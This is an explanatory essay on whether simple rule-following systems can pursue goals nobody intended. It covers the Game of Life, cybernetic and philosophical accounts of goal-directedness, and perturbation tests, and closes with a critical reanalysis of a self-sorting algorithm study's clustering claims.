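# When simple rules seem to seek what their designer did not intend

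## What does it mean to say that simple rules seek something their designer did not intend?

When many parts each follow a short fixed rule, together they can behave in ways the rule does not describe. Birds that respond only to their neighbours form a flock, and a few lines of code can fill a screen with moving shapes. This is usually called emergence. Mathematicians, physicists and biologists have studied it for decades, mostly to understand how simple rules produce complex behaviour. Some researchers now also claim that a few of these systems tend towards a particular result that nobody asked for, and continue to do so when something gets in the way.

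In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) rewrote some textbook methods for sorting numbers so that each number moves itself. They found that numbers following the same method bunched together for a while, though nothing in the code refers to bunching. The claim that simple rules seek something unintended appears near the end of the paper, in a call for ways to "predict and control the properties that such novel behaviors actively seek to maximize". They add that this goes beyond the well-known point that simple rules can have unexpected results.

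To say that a system seeks a property is to predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tried yet. If something blocks its way to the property, it should get there by another way, and if something pushes it away, it should come back. Someone who says only that a regularity is surprising is describing the observer's reaction and makes no such prediction. The claim about seeking could therefore be false even if every observation of bunching is correct.

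The claim is also more modest than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues define a "goal" as "a target state that a system has some ability to reach" despite obstacles, a definition they take from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A goal in this sense requires no awareness, so the claim does not imply that numbers want anything. They also say plainly that everything in their lists follows from the rules. But their wording is inconsistent about what the goal is. They sometimes describe it as bunching as much as possible, and elsewhere as reaching a specific level of bunching, 0.69 on their scale in one case. Anyone testing the claim has to choose between these hypotheses, because they predict different results. If the target is 0.69, extra bunching imposed from outside should shrink back to that level, whereas it should stay if the lists maximise bunching.

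### A rule and a glider

The standard illustration of the familiar, weaker observation is the Game of Life. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised it, and Gardner (1970) introduced it to the public in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*. The game uses an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each with eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. All cells update at once, and each update is called a tick.

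That is the entire *rule*: a fixed instruction that settles what each part does next, given what it can observe. The *state* of the game is the complete list of which cells are live at a given tick. Here are five successive states of a small pattern, with live cells marked #:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
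# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At tick 4, the pattern from tick 0 reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. In open space it will keep crossing the grid forever. Conway's group came across it in 1969 while following another pattern, and called it the glider. Its cells only switch on and off without moving, and the rule contains nothing about motion or direction. The glider's travel is an *emergent behaviour*, a regularity in the whole system that no single rule specifies.

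Many patterns soon stop travelling or growing, and many of these end in the same form. There are five ways to join four live cells edge to edge. Three of the five, as Gardner reports, turn within three ticks into the same six-cell ring, the "beehive", which then never changes. A state that a system moves towards from many starting points is an *attractor*. A system can have an attractor without having a goal, although the word may suggest one. *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* (2025) explains attractors with what is nearly a tautology: stable arrangements tend to persist and unstable ones tend to fall apart. A system observed late enough will therefore mostly contain arrangements that last.

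### Knowing the rule without knowing the result

By October 1970, Conway had tracked a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino for 460 ticks and still could not tell how it would end. People later learned, by running it, that it settles after 1,103 ticks.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) offers a definition based on cases like this. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step after step until the feature appears or fails to. Even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to take every step. For Life as a whole, there is a proof that no general shortcut exists. Gliders can serve as the signals of a working computer, and no procedure can decide for every computation whether it will ever halt, so no procedure can decide for every Life pattern whether it will ever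 settle. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof for the R pentomino in particular, and relies on the fact that nobody has found a way other than simulation.

He contrasts this with strong emergence, the doctrine that wholes have causal powers that do not come from the activity of their parts. He finds that doctrine "uncomfortably like magic", but one can argue about seeking without it. Zhang and colleagues also disclaim magic, using nearly the same word.

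Philosophers still disagree about whether the definition is right. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* argues that the need to simulate is not enough, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, roughly in the way that "a glider heading south-east" is shorter than a list of cells at every tick. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that the lack of a shortcut for a computation guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence.

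The dispute matters less here, though, because weak emergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for seeking. Bedau calls it the rule rather than the exception, and allows that it covers any number of arbitrary and boring features, so showing that the bunching of numbers is weakly emergent would not show that the lists seek to bunch. Weak emergence is also not necessary, because a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature, and anyone can work that out from the wiring without a simulation.

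### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that a system "ended up doing something nobody wanted" may have any of these in mind:

1. Nobody expected the result. Conway followed the R pentomino for 460 ticks without finding out how it would end.
2. Nobody intended it. Lopsided patterns in Life tend to become symmetrical, and symmetry was not among Conway's aims.
3. The system reaches it reliably. Every four ticks, a glider in open space is one cell further along its diagonal.
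4. The system pursues it. When experimenters scrambled the facial features of tadpoles, the features moved to their correct positions as the tadpoles became frogs.

The tadpole case comes from the biology that Zhang and colleagues set out to model. They describe it as closed-loop control, in which the tissue corrects an error by routes that normal development would not have used.

An outcome can be unexpected without being unintended. According to Gardner, Conway chose his rule after long experimentation so that populations would behave unpredictably, which means he intended to be surprised. But he intended nothing in particular about symmetry, so the degree of symmetry in a Life pattern is an *unintended property*, a measurable feature of the state that the designer neither specified nor aimed at.

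Surprise at a result doesn't show that the rules seek it, since surprise wears off. The R pentomino astonished people in 1970 and its outcome is now listed in a reference book, but its cells behave exactly as they did then. The designer's lack of intention is no better as evidence. Symmetry arises in Life because the rule treats left and right alike, so a symmetrical state can only produce another symmetrical state. A pattern that becomes symmetrical therefore stays that way unless something outside disturbs it, and symmetry can accumulate without anything seeking it.

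Reliability is hard to distinguish from pursuit, because a system that pursues something will often reach it reliably. The way to tell them apart is a *perturbation*, a deliberate disturbance of the running system. For example, there are five ways to delete a single live cell from the glider at tick 0. All five can be followed by hand, and none leaves anything gliding. Deleting the top cell leaves a pattern that becomes a beehive in three ticks. Deleting the left-hand cell of the bottom row produces a two-by-two block, and deleting either of the other two cells in that row makes the pattern die out. If the cell at the right of the middle row is deleted, the pattern passes through a T shape and ends as four short blinking bars.

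Nobody planned the glider, Conway's group found it by accident, and it moves regularly, yet nothing in its behaviour works to keep it moving. So none of these three features is enough to show that a pattern is seeking something. One could object that removing a single cell is an unfair test, since that is a fifth of the glider, and a tadpole that lost a fifth of its body might not become a frog either. That is a reasonable worry about relying on one kind of disturbance, and the exact conditions for pursuing a goal are disputed. But a glider can't lose less than one cell, and the burden of proof is on anyone who says it is pursuing a goal.

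### Badly specified goals are a different problem

An unintended goal is easy to confuse with bad instructions. Suppose a programmer scores sorting programs by how many neighbouring pairs they leave in the wrong order, the fewer the better. The winner is a program that overwrites every number with zero, which leaves no pair in the wrong order. The programmer did not want this, but the program achieved the goal as written, so the mistake was in the instructions.

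The bunching numbers differ because they have no score for a designer to reexamine. The experimenters devised a measure of bunching to observe the lists, and no number in a list has access to it. A designer can replace a bad score with a better one, but dealing with an unintended goal first requires finding out which property, if any, the system tends towards. We can take for granted that a program selected for its score is good at getting that score, but we would still need to prove that the lists pursue anything at all.

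### What happens when conditions change

An old-fashioned light bulb and a heater on a thermostat might both hold a small room at twenty degrees on a still day, and a person with only a thermometer could not tell which was warming it. If someone opens a window, the room with the bulb cools, while the heater runs longer. If someone covers one of several radiators on the same thermostat, the others make up for the lost heat.

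A by-product, like the bulb's warmth, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so a designer who dislikes it can usually remove it by changing those conditions. A property that the system pursues may return by a route the designer did not think to close. It is therefore worth telling the two apart. Zhang and colleagues, who have swarm robots, AI systems and engineered tissue in mind, warn that people who treat a capable system as a dumb machine will predict and control it badly, but grant that people who see agency where there is none waste effort.

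Bedau describes a model in which a property returns to its old level after a disturbance, and in which it is easy to misread what is happening. Norman Packard had built an artificial world where simple agents search for resources, reproduce if they find enough, and pass on their search strategies through genes that mutate. In a later version, each agent also carried a gene for its own mutation rate. Nothing in the program set a level for that rate. It drifted at random when it had no effect on survival, but when natural selection could act on it, it fell until it clustered between roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred, where the population was good at gathering resources. At time step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled every search strategy in the population, and uneaten resources accumulated. The mutation rate rose steeply, the population became good at gathering resources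 again, and the rate fell back to its old level.

A hypothesis about how much novelty evolution needs had predicted this result, so it was not very surprising. Even so, the mutation rate returned to a level that nobody had programmed, which neither the glider nor the light bulb could have done. After the disturbance, the population first abandoned that level and returned to it only once the agents were feeding well. This order of events suggests that if the system pursues anything, it is success at gathering resources, with the mutation rate as one of the means. An observer who tracked only the mutation rate might conclude instead that the population was defending that level. A designer who wanted the rate to stay low, and who mistook the low rate for the system's goal, would have had no warning that damage to the search strategies would raise it.

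## What separates pursuing a result from merely reaching it?

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card instead of going round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to her. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not lead to the magnet, whereas Romeo has a fixed goal and can change his path.

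This describes the difference well, but getting past a barrier is a poor test of it. A stream flows round a boulder and rises behind a dam until it spills over, yet few people would say it is pursuing the sea. Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have looked for more exact conditions. Five ordinary objects show where those conditions give different answers. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. A pendulum with some friction ends up hanging straight down. A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and a tree grows to its full size even if it loses branches on the way.

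### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the answer that became the basis of cybernetics. It calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological, the paper's term for goal-directed, if negative feedback controls it, so that the object's error, its remaining distance from the goal, affects what it does next in a way that reduces the error.

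A torpedo that steers towards a ship meets all these conditions. A clock does not, however regular it is, because its movement is not directed towards a final condition. They concede that the vagueness of "may be interpreted" makes the definition of purpose "operationally largely meaningless", and rely on feedback to make it precise.

A machine can pursue a result without reaching it. One that follows a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and swing wider each time until it misses the light, even though its error in following the light controls its movement throughout. A snake can hit a frog without feedback, because it strikes too fast for a signal from the frog to change the strike. If the frog jumps in time, the snake misses, whereas a homing torpedo would turn to follow a moving ship. Rosenblueth and his colleagues class the snake's strike as purposeful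 behaviour without feedback, which seems to conflict with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback.

The thermostat passes, since its heater supplies the warmth and the gap between the actual and the set temperature switches the heater on. The marble and the pendulum fail, because whoever lifts them supplies the energy they spend on the way down. This is a thin reason for excluding them. For small swings, a pendulum with friction obeys

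θ″ = −(g/L)θ − cθ′

where θ is the angle from the vertical, each prime marks a rate of change, g is the strength of gravity, L is the length of the pendulum and c depends on the friction. The larger the angle, the harder gravity pulls the bob back, just as a good heater runs harder in a colder room. The equation contains an error and a correction, so feedback in the purely mathematical sense does not separate the pendulum from the thermostat.

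If a storm tilts a young tree, its shoots turn upwards again, which looks like correction of an error. But trees stop getting taller partly because they cannot carry sugars any further up and down the trunk, and that kind of limit does not involve comparing the tree's height with a target.

The same distinction matters in biology. In a talk to roboticists, *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, Levin, one of the three researchers behind the sorting experiment, contrasts error correction with open-loop emergence. In open-loop emergence, the parts carry out their steps regardless of the result. Levin says such processes can easily be reliable and produce complex results, so his evidence for goals in living tissue comes from disturbing the tissue.

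To become a frog, a tadpole has to move its eyes, nostrils and mouth to new places. In the scrambled tadpoles, which had eyes on the back of the head and the mouth off to one side, these organs took new paths and stopped where they belong in a frog's face. Biologists used to think that each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, but then an eye that started two millimetres out of place would still be two millimetres out of place in the frog.

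This rules out fixed displacements but doesn't show how the correction works. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes how chemical gradients spanning a whole embryo guide cells according to their position. Such a gradient could bring an eye to its place from anywhere on the head, much as the slope of a bowl brings a marble to the bottom. Ruling out open-loop emergence is therefore not enough to distinguish how a tadpole's eye reaches its place from how a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl.

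### The marble problem

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined directed behavior by how a response matches its circumstances. When a falcon chases a vole, each may go left or right, and the falcon catches the vole only if their directions match. On Sommerhoff's definition, the falcon's turn is directed at the catch if the turn and the vole's run both depend on something earlier, such as the vole's first step, and a different first step would have changed both so that they still matched.

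The philosopher Ernest Nagel made two conditions central to goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is persistent if and only if, for disturbances within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

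Neither condition mentions a designer. Tugby points out that on this view a designer's intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a particular goal. A system that came about by accident could have one. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a weapon whose design directs it at innocent people, although its maker did not intend this. If Nagel's approach is right, a system can have a goal its designer did not intend, and asking the designer cannot settle what that goal is.

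But a marble in a bowl meets both conditions. It reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if someone flicks it. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel saw it too, and admitted that if everything that restores an equilibrium counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly every process and become superfluous.

Nagel's remedy was an independence condition he took from Sommerhoff. Within limits, any value of one relevant variable must be compatible with any value of the others. The standard example is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so close its steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. A pendulum seems different, because the laws of physics fix the force that pulls the bob back at each angle.

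Bedau tries six versions of this remedy and finds fault with each. Requiring two independent variables admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces that push a system off course to be independent of those that bring it back also excludes working governors, since a governor works by making one depend on the other. Nagel therefore allowed dependence where the system itself creates it. Bedau answers that a bowl also creates this dependence for a marble inside it, because without the bowl, moving the marble would not produce any force that brings it back. This seems right, since gravity alone would not return a marble to any particular place.

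Bedau concludes that the marble's movement is not goal-directed because it has no value. If an animal had an organ of balance made of something like a marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movements would be good for the animal, so Bedau would count it as part of a goal-directed system. Water is good for a tree in the same sense, because a tree has interests even though it has no wishes. Bedau claims only that value is necessary, not that it is sufficient, and allows in a note that the behaviour may not have to be useful if somebody believed or intended that it would be.

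*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) raises a related objection to treating any system that restores a preferred state as an agent. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all restore such a state. But a thermostat gets its function from a user or designer, while the processes in a cell help to maintain the organisation that keeps them going.

On Bedau's view, two systems could respond identically to every disturbance even though only one of them has a goal, so experiments on the systems alone could not show which one has it. This may be correct as an analysis of the word "goal". But someone who wants to predict or prevent a behaviour doesn't need to settle the question, because a property that returns after every attempt to remove it causes the same trouble whether or not it benefits anything.

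### Accepting the marble

McShea and Babcock accept that the marble is goal-directed, though only slightly. In their field theory, persistence and plasticity arise when something small moves inside a larger structure that can guide it wherever it strays. A dung beetle, for example, steers by the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile. A watch linked to a phone corrects itself when it runs slow because the signal reaches it wherever it goes, whereas an old mechanical watch stays slow. *Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea, 2016) argues that the small thing also needs some freedom, and that the characteristic behaviour appears when its tendency to wander and the larger structure's guidance are in balance.

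McShea and Babcock measure the degree of goal-directedness by how many levels of guidance are nested within one another and how many such systems run side by side. The beetle has many levels and the marble only one, which matches most people's intuitions, but a system can be more complex without being better at reaching a goal. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from the bob of another, with a magnet powered by a waterfall and a length that varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. It is far more complicated than an ordinary pendulum but no better at returning to rest.

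Another way to deal with the marble is to ask whether the result needs a continuing supply of energy or matter. Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) defines a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. The system automatically compensates for disturbances as long as it stays within the attractor's basin, the set of states from which it moves to the attractor. This definition excludes a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which needs no such supply to stay there, but includes a thermostat, whose heating system has to burn fuel to keep a room warmer than the street. *A Research Story*, Center Leo Apostel's account of Heylighen's project in Brussels, lists thermostats among goal-directed systems.

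A pendulum hanging still is at equilibrium. In a clock, a falling weight supplies energy by giving the pendulum a small push on each swing, and after a nudge the pendulum settles back to its usual swing. That usual swing is an attractor far from equilibrium, so the clock's pendulum appears to qualify, as does a candle flame. However, Rosenblueth and his colleagues used a clock as their example of orderly behaviour without a purpose.

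Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* describes self-maintenance as the primary goal and uses resilience, the ability to survive disturbances, as its observable sign. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) looks for the beginnings of goal-directedness in networks of chemical reactions that can maintain themselves, and defines perturbation, action and goal for them. On this approach, any such network is directed at maintaining itself from the moment it exists, although a fragile one may collapse at the slightest disturbance.

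### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, called the basin, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The definition covers computer programs as well as objects. Flint treats whatever does the optimising as part of the system, so the definition does not require identifying an engine or a mind inside it.

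One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. When x is 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates keep falling towards 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone interfered with it like that.

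The basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which includes every number the computer can store. Starting from −1, the program finds the negative root, −1.414. Starting from 0, it stops at once because the slope there is zero. Starting from 30, its next estimate is about −78, and later estimates swing further and further out, like the machine that overshoots the light. These limits are easy to miss even in a program this short, so they have to be worked out or measured for each system.

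The example also shows that plasticity and persistence can be the same thing. The program's next estimate depends only on its present one, so changing the estimate to 3 halfway through has the same effect as starting from 3. This holds for any system whose next state depends only on its current state, provided that "state" includes everything that affects what the system does next. An experimenter who has already tried different starting states has to disturb something else, such as the rules or the surroundings, to learn more about such a system.

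Flint makes this point with a ball in a valley. The ball reaches the bottom even if someone changes its position or speed, but a barrier across the slope stops it. A capable robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint says that the valley with the robot optimises more strongly because it can cope with more kinds of disturbance, and treats the difference as one of degree. The robot also brings weaknesses, since cutting one of its wires may disable it.

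Altering a few memory cells can also change the robot's target, and it will then take the ball to the new place just as reliably. Flint calls this retargetability. A thermostat has it, because a small turn of the dial changes the temperature the heater works towards, but no comparably small change sends a marble to a new resting place. Retargetability seems to distinguish the thermostat from the marble better than the source of their energy does. But pursuit cannot require it, because a tree is hard to retarget. Flint notes that to make a tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the genes in all its cells at once.

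The bottle cap fails for a simpler reason: its target states are the same as its starting states, so the system has nothing to move towards. Water already in the bottle stays there, but a drop outside it does not move back in. A tree does move towards a small set of states, those in which it is fully grown, and Flint notes that it can still do this after someone cuts it down at the base of the trunk.

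*Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of this kind include very simple attractors, while people are usually interested in optimisation because it is impressive or surprising. One could also describe any system as optimising for exactly what happened, a problem that any numerical measure of goal-seeking has to overcome. Flint's requirement that the target be small helps, but it does not specify how small.

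Some of the verdicts below are the proponents' own, and others follow from applying their conditions.

| Account | Marble | Pendulum with friction | Thermostat and heater | Bottle cap | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | yes for growing upright, doubtful for size |
| Plasticity and persistence alone | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nagel, with independence | no, though Bedau disagrees | no, though Bedau disagrees | yes | no | yes |
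| Bedau | only if useful | only if useful | yes | no | yes |
| McShea and Babcock | slightly | slightly | yes | doubtful | yes |
| Heylighen | no | no, unless driven | yes | no | yes |
| Flint | weakly | weakly | yes | no | yes |

The cap is a doubtful case for McShea and Babcock because they count boundaries among the structures that can guide things, and a closed bottle carries its water along when someone moves it. The rest of the disagreement is almost entirely about the marble and the pendulum. Nobody disputes how a marble moves, so the useful question about an unfamiliar system is which disturbances it can overcome.

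### Five ways to disturb a system

Tugby discusses a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse comes. It may be waiting for a mouse, but nothing it has done so far rules out a bird. It would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go for a bowl of cream, and it might ignore the mouse if its owner offered it salmon just then. It doesn't help to say that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, because that is true of anything. Tugby therefore suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than a summary of it. Even a careful experiment can mislead, because one failure does not rule out a goal and one success fits several goals, so it helps to disturb the system in more than one way.

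1. Change the start. If the property appears from only a few initial states, it probably depends on something special about them. If it appears from most of them, the system is plastic with respect to that property, but so is a marble.

2. Undo progress. Set the property back during a run and leave everything else alone. A heater on a timer may warm a room to twenty degrees in an hour, but if someone opens a window after it has switched off, the room stays cold. That is how an open-loop process fails. If the property recovers, then its current level, or something connected with it, must affect what happens next.

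3. Block the usual route. If the system stops at the barrier, as the filings do, it probably has a fixed path. If it gets past, it has at least one other way to the result. A detour that begins by leading away from the result is stronger evidence, because a simple pull towards the result would not produce it. Water rising behind a dam is a warning to try several kinds of barrier before drawing a conclusion.

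4. Move the target. A torpedo follows a ship that changes course, but a snake that has already struck cannot follow the frog. If the system follows, the experimenter has found something that determines where it goes, and perhaps a way to control it. If it heads for the old place, it was aimed in advance. This test can also separate goals that normally coincide: with the mouse on one side of the room and the cream on the other, the cat has to choose.

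5. Remove the information that the system would need. Put a thermostat's sensor in a box that stays at twenty degrees, and the heater will stay off while the room freezes. This shows that the heater was responding to the sensor, and also that the thermostat controls the temperature at the sensor and only indirectly that of the room. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, makes a similar claim about animals, which on his view control what they perceive. If the property appears just as reliably without the information, correction of that error cannot be what produces it. The test matters for the sorting lists, because no number in them can observe which method its neighbours follow. An experimenter would first have to check, however, that the system cannot get the same information indirectly, from something else that varies with the property.

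## Did the sorting elements seek to cluster?

The lists that Zhang, Goldstein and Levin studied consist of elements, each of which holds a number and moves itself by one of three rules, called bubble, insertion and selection. In lists that mix the rules, elements of the same type, meaning those with the same rule, cluster together for a while. The researchers proposed a mundane explanation for this clustering before any critic did. Elements with a faster rule would reach their places first and so end up next to others of their type, until slower elements caught up and split the groups. They conclude that this difference in speed can account for the clustering. Yet they end the paper by asking what such behaviour seeks to maximise, which there is little reason to ask if speed is a sufficient explanation.

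### Three numbers at two speeds

A list of three numbers is enough to test whether speed alone can make clustering rise and then fall. This example is new, not one of the published experiments. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 start in any order, and all follow the bubble rule, under which an element swaps with a neighbour whenever the two are in the wrong order. One element is active. It can swap with the other two, which are passive and start no swaps of their own until it has none left to make. Six starting orders and three choices of active element make 18 cases.

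Now count the neighbouring pairs with the same label. Only the two passive elements can match, so the count is 1 if they are side by side and 0 if the active element stands between them. In this case the active element, marked with a star, is the 2:

```
3  2* 1    start                              0
2* 3  1    the active element has stopped     1
2* 1  3    the passive elements now act       1
1  2* 3    sorted                             0
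```

Over all 18 cases, the average count starts at 2/3. In nine of them, the passive elements begin in the right order, the active element completes the sorting by itself, and the average stays at 2/3. In the other nine, the passive elements begin in the wrong order. The active element cannot stop between them, because it would have to be larger than the one on its left and smaller than the one on its right, and the left one is larger. The passive elements therefore always end up side by side, which raises the overall average to 5/6. Once the passive elements act, every list becomes 1, 2, 3 and the average returns to 2/3.

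By the same reasoning, with two active and two passive numbers, the average starts at 1, rises to at least 7/6 and returns to 1, so the rise is not due to the uneven split of one against two. In a list of any length, once the active elements can no longer move, any neighbouring pair still in the wrong order consists of two passive elements.

Zhang and colleagues write that nobody could predict the clustering in advance, since no rule refers to an element's type. But a type can affect the outcome through timing, even if no element observes the type. This does not prove that speed caused the clustering in their runs, which had a hundred elements and no strict division into an active and a passive phase.

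### Were some elements really slower?

A bubble element can swap with the neighbour on either side. An insertion element can swap only with a larger number directly to its left, and only once everything to its left is in order. A selection element starts with the leftmost position as its target. If a larger number is there, the two change places, however far apart they are. If a smaller number is there, the element's target moves one position to the right.

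Zhang and colleagues compared the speeds of these rules by counting swaps. Sorting a list of a hundred elements took 1,095.5 swaps on average when every element followed the selection rule, 2,448.8 with the bubble rule and 2,482.8 with the insertion rule. They inferred that selection is faster and that the other two are about equal.

This comparison cannot reveal a difference in pace between bubble and insertion, because the number of swaps does not depend on when either kind of element moves. Both rules only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one inversion, a pair of numbers anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. A random list of a hundred numbers has 4,950 pairs, and on average half of them, 2,475, are inversions. Either rule must therefore take about 2,475 swaps on average, and so must a mixture of the two, for which the paper reports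 2,476.02.

Most insertion elements sit still at first, because they move only when everything to their left is already in order, which at the start is true only near the left end of the list. Bubble elements can move right away, anywhere in the list. A mixture of the two therefore begins much like the three-number example, with about half the elements active and most of the others passive. This could explain why that mixture clusters at all, which is puzzling if we assume the two rules are equally fast.

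The actual pace also depends on the computer. Each element runs as a separate thread, a strand of the program that takes turns with the others. An insertion element has to check everything on its left, while a bubble element checks two neighbours. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many turns each type got.

### How much clustering was there?

They measured clustering by the aggregation value, the chance that an element's neighbour has the same type. As a control they ran lists in which the two "types" were really the same rule under different labels. These are the highest values the preprint gives:

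| Mixture | Control: labels only | Different rules, no repeated numbers | Different rules, repeated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The control peaks are all well above 0.5, although labels that make no difference should not cluster. One is as high as the peak for a real mixture of bubble and insertion. The control peaks are probably this high because each is the highest point of a noisy series. In a random arrangement of a hundred elements, half of each type, the aggregation value is typically within about 0.05 of 0.5. A run passes through many arrangements, most of them nearly identical to the one before. If that amounts to ten independent arrangements, the highest value will average about 0.58, and with fifty it will average about 0.61.

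So the right baseline for 0.72 is 0.65, not 0.5, which leaves excesses of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12 in the three mixtures. These are small but probably real. Zhang and colleagues ran each control a hundred times, with a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.05. If the mixed runs varied about as much, even the smallest excess is about seven standard errors.

Picking peaks may also explain why the paper seems to contradict itself. According to a figure legend, the control does not deviate significantly from 50% and the mixtures peak at 60%. The legend and the text are consistent if the legend refers to the average curve over a hundred runs and the text refers to the average of each run's highest point. The true rise would then be nearer 0.1 than 0.2. For the mixture of all three rules, the paper gives a starting value of 0.5 and a peak of 0.62. Chance would give about a third with three equally common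 types, so that result is hard to interpret until someone reruns the experiment.

### What the repeated numbers show

With a hundred different numbers, sorting eventually breaks up any cluster. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 10, with ten copies of each. A run of ten fives is correctly sorted however the types are arranged within it, so clusters could survive to the end, and they did in the two mixtures that included selection.

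In published conversations with the neuroscientist Karl Friston (*Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*) and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms (*Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*), Levin has since said this result shows that clustering goes higher when the pressure is off. The preprint's figures don't support that. Peak clustering was higher with repeated numbers than without them in only one of the three mixtures, and there by 0.02. Repeated numbers did increase the clustering at the end of the run.

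In the mixture of bubble and insertion, clustering peaked 13% of the way through. Zhang and colleagues take the contrast with the other two mixtures as support for the speed explanation, since they regard bubble and insertion as equally fast. But there is a simpler reason for the contrast. A bubble or insertion element could overtake an equal number only by swapping with it, and both rules swap only unequal neighbours. The ten fives therefore finish in the order in which they started, a property computer scientists call stability. Their types were in random order at the start, so they are in random order at the end. Selection elements can jump over others, which lets equal numbers change places. The contrast is compatible with the speed explanation, but it would appear whatever the speeds were.

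The suggestion that the lists aim for a specific level of clustering, such as 0.69, also comes from the repeated numbers. That figure is the maximum for the mixture of bubble and selection, and the paper elsewhere gives the same mixture's average final value as 0.65. If 0.69 is an average of high points, the lists neither settle at that level nor defend it.

Speed cannot be the only cause of clustering in every version of the experiment. When one type sorted upwards and the other downwards, the lists never became sorted and the aggregation values finished above 0.5. Neighbours of opposite types with different numbers are always in the wrong order for one of them, whereas neighbours of the same type can be in the right order for both. Mixed pairs are therefore less likely to last, although how much less depends on which of the two can move.

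### Does a list retreat to get round an obstacle?

The other evidence for goal-seeking is what Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification. They added frozen elements, which do not carry out the moves their rule prescribes, and found that a list sometimes becomes less sorted before it becomes more sorted. They compare this with Romeo going round the wall in James's example.

Their measure of order compares only neighbours. Suppose a bubble list reads 2, 4, 1, 3 and the 4 swaps with the 1, giving 2, 1, 4, 3. Before the swap, one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order (4 and 1). Now two are (2 and 1, 4 and 3), so the list appears less ordered. But the number of inversions, which are pairs in the wrong order whether or not they are neighbours, has fallen from three to two, because the swap corrected the order of 4 and 1 and left the order of every other pair unchanged.

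Every bubble swap removes one inversion in this way, with or without frozen elements, so by this measure a bubble list never moves further from sorted order. Inversions are only one choice of measure, but they are better suited to measuring distance for elements that can only swap with neighbours, because the number of inversions is also the smallest number of neighbour swaps that would sort the list.

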